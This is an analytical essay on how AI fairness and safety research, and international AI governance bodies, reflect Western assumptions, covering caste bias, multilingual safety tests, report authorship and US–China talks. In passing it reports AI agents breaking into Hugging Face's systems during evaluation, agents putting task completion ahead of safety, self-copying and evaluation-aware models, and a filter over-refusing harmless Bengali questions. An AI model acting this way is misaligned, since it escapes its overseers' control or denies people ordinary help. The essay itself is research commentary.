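Most studies at FAccT use data about people in Western countries. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues at Google argue that the field's methods also contain Western assumptions. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and studied AI systems in use in India. They point out that fairness researchers have mostly looked at race and gender and have borrowed many of their definitions from American law.

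One popular definition is called equal opportunity. For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, it requires that

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

In words, the bank should approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. To check this, an auditor needs a list of the groups that matter, each borrower's group, and records that describe the right person. In India, all three can be missing:

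- An auditor who checks only race and gender will not notice a bank that turns down Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest. Religion matters too.
- Public data seldom give a person's caste or religion, so auditors have to guess from clues such as surnames. Postcodes help less than in America, because slums and expensive houses often share one.
- Many people share phones, and male heads of household often answer surveys for women. One interviewee had studied women who borrowed in male relatives' names to avoid a biased credit score.

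The last problem can make an unfair bank look fair. Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of reliable male borrowers. Of 100 reliable women, 50 expect a refusal and borrow in a male relative's name. The bank approves 40 of the other 50, which is also 80 per cent. The bank therefore passes the test, although half of the women felt unable to apply in their own names and its records credit their repayments to men.

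Nearly all interviewees proposed a different standard, based on the quotas that India's constitution allows for disadvantaged groups. A quota fixes a group's share of places, while equal opportunity compares how the system treats people who deserve the same decision. A system can meet either standard and fail the other. Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that correcting a model may be "window dressing" if people can't challenge its decisions.

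The researchers relied on expert testimony and did not measure how often audits fail. They held every interview in English, and 12 of the 36 interviewees lived outside India. But the specific problems they describe are easy to check, and later researchers have confirmed an important part of their argument.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models on questions that a short text leaves unanswered, so the right reply is that nobody can tell. The text hints at a person's group through details typical of that group, without naming it. A score of zero means a model does not lean towards the stereotype. The open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, the highest figure for any characteristic tested. Two closed models did better: Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. When the text contained the answer, scores for caste fell to between 0.03 and 0.14.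 An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the open models' strongest bias.

Other teams have built related tools. *IndiCASA* (2025) is a set of sentences for measuring bias about caste, religion, disability, gender and social class. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the leader of India's anti-caste movement, describes a way to reduce such bias while a model is generating text. These projects add Indian groups to a kind of test developed largely in America. BBQ, the question format behind *ImplicitBBQ*, comes from New York University. None of the projects addresses shared phones or a rejected borrower's right to appeal, which were at least as important to the 2021 argument.

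### Safety tests beyond English

English is the default in safety research as well as in fairness research. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. Researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, and half of the papers that studied only English never named the language. These figures reflect the language studied rather than the researchers' location, so a paper from a team in Beijing that tests a model in English counts towards English.

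Many tests in other languages begin as English ones. Native speakers wrote or supplied all the material for only eight of the 37 that Mustafa and Wu examined. Translated tests can miss local dangers. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, includes categories that the standard Western lists omit, such as regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. For a Bengali test, 30 speakers wrote 3,000 items, some about etiquette during power cuts.

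Only seven of the 27 safety tests in the review focus on languages with little data, against nine of the ten tests of general ability. Like the organisers of the African and Latin American meetings, many researchers who work on these languages first want to know whether AI is useful in them at all. Mustafa and Wu's scores are rough, since two raters gave the same score only about half the time, but the test counts depend less on judgement.

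Government institutes have tried testing models in several languages at once. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore, with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK but not China. The group gave two older open-weight models the same questions in up to ten languages. On average, people judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent, though on privacy the English results were worse than those in several other languages.

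Some questions made little sense after translation. One from a Japanese dataset was translated into Telugu, a language of southern India, but still asked about the family of a man in Yokohama. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some questions no longer tested misuse.

The institutes also tried using an AI model to mark the answers. Its marks differed from the human markers' on 19 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 11 per cent in Mandarin. Many researchers rely on such models because human markers are expensive, so they may be misjudging safety in these languages.

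*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that safety judgements agreed across 12 South Asian languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. If "agreed" means that all 12 judgements were the same, agreement could be this low even if most answers were safe. If a model answered safely 85 per cent of the time in every language, with failures falling at random, all 12 answers would be safe for only about 14 per cent of prompts (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14). The result is still a problem, because when failures fall on different prompts in each language, an English test can't show which Tamil questions are risky.

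Too much caution can also do harm. Mustafa and Wu cite a defensive filter that blocked 87 per cent of harmless questions in Bengali because the text was unfamiliar. Only five of the 27 safety tests systematically measure this kind of mistake.

Researchers are now studying frontier safety topics in these languages too. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examined whether models act differently when tested in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. One of the four models tested was Indian and two were Chinese. An American model, Claude Opus, translated the prompts from English.

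### Two readings of the convergence

Labenz gives two explanations for the similarity between Chinese and Western safety research. Both sides are building essentially the same technology, so their researchers run into the same problems. They can also read and copy each other's work, and he thinks most ideas have gone from West to East.

Research on language models in general offers some support for the first explanation. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, sorted papers from 77 computer science conferences into 50 topics. Researchers in the United States, China and the UK all worked heavily on reasoning, adapting models efficiently and reducing made-up answers, and they did not need a safety movement to interest them in these problems. But researchers in the three countries attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so some of this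 similarity could come from copying.

Agents are a stronger case. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes several Chinese studies of agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety. Anyone who gives an agent real work is likely to notice this eventually, regardless of what research they have read.

International agreement on research priorities can overstate how widely those priorities are shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba and Huawei. Its third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI. But most contributors were already interested in AI safety, and a consensus document leaves out what people disagree about. None of the section headings in the Singapore Consensus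 mentions political content or discrimination.

The order in which papers appeared would be better evidence. If the technology raises the problems, Chinese researchers should sometimes publish on a problem first, and the timing of their papers should track the arrival of capable Chinese models more closely than the publication of Western papers. To test this, someone would need to date the first serious work on perhaps 20 such problems in each country and trace the citations between them. A December 2024 Chinese paper on AI systems that copy themselves would be a good place to start.

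Comparing Chinese research groups would also help. Some have members who trained abroad or visit places like Constellation, and others have little foreign contact. If both kinds of group take up the same topics at about the same time, shared problems are the more likely cause. If the well-connected groups start years earlier, Western ideas probably spread through them. Papers published only in Chinese would be especially useful because their authors have less reason to please foreign reviewers.

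Another test would be whether Chinese researchers are interested in dangers that no current model shows. A researcher can discover by experiment that an agent cheats, but has to be persuaded by argument that a future superintelligence might escape. Chinese interest in escape would therefore be better evidence of the spread of ideas than interest in cheating.

For now, shared problems seem to better explain the work on agents, made-up answers and cyberattacks, while the spread of Western ideas better explains the choice of harm categories and much of the vocabulary. The case for Western influence is stronger still in research on fairness. Race and gender became standard categories even for tests of systems used in India, where caste and religion were obvious things to check.

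## Who sits on the bodies that set international AI rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew about two-thirds of its writers from British or American institutions and only one from a Chinese organisation. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a much wider membership. Both groups only supply governments with evidence, so neither can make rules that bind a developer. Presidents and economic officials made the recent AI agreements between the United States and China, and they are free to ignore what either group writes.

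### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, chairs it. The report lists the writers' institutions but not their countries, so the count below places each of the 34 writers in the country where their institution has its main office. The count excludes advisers, reviewers and administrative staff. The "senior writers" are the chair, the lead writers, the chapter leads and the core writers.

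| Country of institution | Senior writers | Writing group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| United States | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not placed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 24 | 34 |

Three people are not assigned to a country. Two are independent, and the third works for a small research group that is hard to place. Epoch AI counts as American, although its staff work in many places.

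The team's make-up can be compared with McAleese's headcount of technical staff and ETO's counts of safety articles:

| | Writing team | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 56% | 21% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 32% | 23% | 4% | 6% |
| China | 3% | 2% | 12% | 16% |

The American share of the team is close to the American share of highly cited articles. Britain's share of the team is about five times its share of highly cited articles, but close to its 30 per cent share of policy and governance staff in McAleese's count. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat also come from the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other five come from Mila in Montreal. China, by contrast, produces many papers but has hardly any writers on the team. Each person accounts for three percentage points,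 so small differences between countries are not meaningful, but a difference of eleven people to one is large.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only writer at a Chinese organisation. The team has another member with knowledge of China, Scott Singer, who led the Carnegie study of CnAISDA.

### Writing and advising

The report also has an Expert Advisory Panel with a much wider membership. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not listed, though the list may be incomplete.

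The panel members give "technical feedback only" on the report and don't write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the writers then send a combined draft to the panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. A Kenyan member, for example, can point out an error or a missing study but can't add a chapter or block a conclusion. Governments have much more power over the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

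Keeping governments away from the text protects the writers from political pressure, but it also lets them decide what the report covers. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which removed much of what AI ethics researchers study. Bengio says they did this after extensive consultation and to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

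In a foreword to the report, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and asks for fair access to computing and data. His priorities differ somewhat from those of the report, which has sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control but no separate section on any of the subjects he raises.

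The senior advisers include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Teresa Ludermir in Brazil and Álvaro Soto, who directs Chile's national AI centre. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. None of the 18 is a Chinese AI developer. This absence may matter more than the shortage of Chinese writers, because the report has a section on open-weight models and Chinese companies make many of the best ones.

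### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The secretary-general chose 40, taking into account expertise, discipline, region, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two members may have the same nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial and professional interests.

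IISD (2026), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, lists the members' countries. Sorted by the UN's own regional groups, they compare with the *International AI Safety Report* like this:

| UN regional group | UN panel members | Countries named as nominating advisers to the safety report | Writers of the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 13 | 30 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 | 1 |
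| Africa | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Not placed | 0 | 0 | 3 |

"Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Even on the UN panel, this group holds more than a third of the seats, though it makes up only about 15 per cent of the UN's member states.

The UN's column would look more Western if it classified members by workplace, as the writers' column does. CTV News reports that Joelle Barral, a French member, works for Google DeepMind, and that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian member, works for a Microsoft laboratory. The Ethiopian seat would count as American if seats were classified by the employer's headquarters. The UN's rule brings in people who know several countries well, but it doesn't make them independent of the companies that dominate the field.

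China's two members on the UN's AI scientific panel are Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026). Neither is a leader of CnAISDA, the association that represents China in AI safety talks.

The American government opposed the panel even though two of the panel's members are American. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote in February and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against them. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian member, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank. China's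 representative supported the panel and wanted it to treat help for countries with less expertise (capacity-building) as a core issue.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after its appointment, and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, including human rights, culture, child safety, agriculture and economic effects as well as security. The General Assembly's mandate probably explains this breadth at least as well as the members' nationalities do.

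The panel's first short brief, from September, covered a subject that would also have fit the *International AI Safety Report*. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

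The panel, which has eight African and four Latin American or Caribbean members, chose frontier risk for its first brief. This is some evidence that researchers outside California and London care about the subject. But Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the incident was so prominent that almost any scientific panel on AI might have picked it.

The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Having members from many countries does not prevent such conflicts, especially if the same few foundations pay for AI safety work in many countries.

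### Scientists' dialogues

Chinese scientists play a much larger part in unofficial meetings. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the American organisation Safe AI Forum has run since October 2023. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay by Yaqi Li, counts five sessions, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, including ones on systems that copy themselves without permission and on help with developing weapons. Bengio and Yao attended the Shanghai session on deception in July 2025.

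A second series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, has held 12 rounds since 2019, continuing through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Its most concrete product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. This should help the two countries' negotiators notice when one word has two meanings, as *anquan* does.

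Li argues that such cooperation has lasted because it needs no government money or permission, and because its participants know one another. Some of them come from a very small circle. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, and Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, both had ties to GovAI. Chinese scientists take part in the dialogues as equals, but people from the established safety network do much of the organising. Researchers in countries without a famous AI scientist or a well-connected organiser are less likely to be invited.

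The dialogues' influence on policy is hard to show. Li writes that the participants advise their own governments, but that their work has little influence in Washington, where a separate group of security experts shapes policy. Li has held a research post at Fudan University, which hosted one of the meetings his essay cites as progress, so he may be inclined to see them favourably.

### Institutes, summits and proposed organisations

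China does not belong to the network of government AI safety institutes. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and none were from Latin America.

The politics around the network have changed since it began. Li recounts that the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and that the network did the same in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work well enough, and China could join a measurement network without accepting Western views about superintelligence. But the name was probably never the obstacle to China joining, because testing powerful models together means sharing information about weaknesses that have military uses.

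China has taken part in the summits since Bletchley. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and blocs signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused, even though neither had been excluded and both are well represented among AI safety writers. Including a country therefore doesn't guarantee that it will support the result.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit instead of the AI Safety Summit, the name used at Bletchley. Vaishnaw's foreword reflects this change of emphasis by focusing on access and inclusion. A host can change a summit's subject this way even if its researchers have written little of the evidence.

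China has also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping called for at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in late 2025. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Chinese leaders repeated the proposal at several international meetings but gave few details. It is hard to tell whether the organisation would compete with the UN or mostly help poorer countries use AI, because it is unclear who could join, how members would vote and whether the organisation would test models.

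Britain's latest proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Andy Burnham called for it in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, and Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Working through the G20 would bring in China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which were not founding members of the institute network, but would still leave out most countries.

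### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had held no official talks on AI for two years when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two presidents then agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Officials discussed AI again, alongside trade, the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

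The September summit produced two specific commitments. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for each country to contact the other about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But it was not clear what counted as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other.

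Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happened, evaluators in Shanghai and Washington could compare results even though China is not in the institute network.

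Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then, in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version is much weaker, since it would allow a drone to choose a target during an operation that a general had already approved.

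EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to address safety together. It is unclear whether the new dialogue has begun. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

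Bessent and He are economic officials, not AI researchers. Safety researchers may have influenced them indirectly, since incident reporting and testing before release are familiar proposals in the field. But nobody seems to have traced how these ideas reached the two governments, and officials could have borrowed them from aviation or nuclear diplomacy.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

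The clearest case of an agenda from California meeting resistance elsewhere is the reception of Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down frontier AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to restrict Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. Beijing was almost bound to reject these proposals.

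ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world. In response, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept China from getting the best computing hardware.

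This reaction doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to a slowdown proposal without chip controls, because Chinese officials could not accept the slowdown in Amodei's plan without seeming to accept the controls too. Trump also rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Senior Chinese scientists' response is more informative because they discussed the idea itself. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, who directs a large government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". Gao co-wrote the 2021 article on the dangers of human-level AI, so he knows the arguments for caution. Kanchwala reports that Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

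Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to who was making the proposal. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. That is a fair objection to company executives who would help design the limits on their competitors. But vested interests also drive market forces, and many safety researchers fear competition between companies more than anything else.

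Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, Gao's plan to restrict only the dangerous systems would be hard to carry out, because developers might identify them too late.

There was more agreement than the headlines suggest. Amodei's later proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This partly overlaps with Gao's worry about systems that rewrite their goals. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and thought the United States and China should first agree on what counts as an AI accident.

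A slowdown has also come up in private conversations. Maxwell said that when Concordia AI's delegation visited American laboratories, researchers there asked whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia's leaders said the talks covered ways to coordinate a slowdown. They can't speak for Beijing, so the researchers' question remains unanswered.

### Legitimacy and expertise

Many governments believe that people will trust international assessments of AI only if people from many countries help to make them. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Britain's representative said the panel's legitimacy depended partly on its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. A group of developing countries, speaking jointly with China, asked for fair inclusion in decisions about AI. By that standard, the *International AI Safety Report* has a weakness, because the writers whose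 location can be identified include nobody from Africa, Latin America, or any part of Asia outside China.

The usual reply is that expertise and access to the most capable models are themselves concentrated. Expertise could explain the number of American writers, since their share of the team matches the American share of highly cited safety articles. It does not explain why Britain has as many writers as the United States, or why China has one when its highly cited articles would suggest about five. Those figures use ETO's broad definition, so China's share of expertise on frontier risks could be lower. But Concordia AI lists 28 Chinese research groups that work on frontier safety, so the organisers should be able to find more Chinese writers.

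The argument from access is weaker. None of the 34 writers lists a frontier AI company as an employer. Their task was to summarise existing research, and a professor in Nairobi can read the same papers as one in Toronto. Access matters much more when people test unreleased models or investigate an incident such as the one at Hugging Face. Even then, access depends on what a company chooses to share, and scientists in most of Britain and America have no better access than scientists elsewhere.

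Adding writers mainly to widen the range of nationalities could bring in some who know less about the subject, or who feel obliged to defend their government. The UN panel's members are chosen from thousands of applicants, which limits the first problem. The second is harder to avoid, as Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member shows.

Wider authorship would also add less political support than its advocates sometimes imply, because governments judge proposals largely by what they stand to lose. The United States voted against a UN panel with two American members. Beijing objected to Amodei's chip controls, and a Chinese co-author would not have made them more acceptable.

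Authorship probably matters more for technical texts that officials in several countries must use. If Americans alone define an "AI incident", they may leave out failures that Chinese regulators consider serious, and Chinese writers alone might include political content that the US government would never report. An incident channel needs a definition that both sides can apply quickly, and Chinese and American specialists are more likely to produce one if they write it together.
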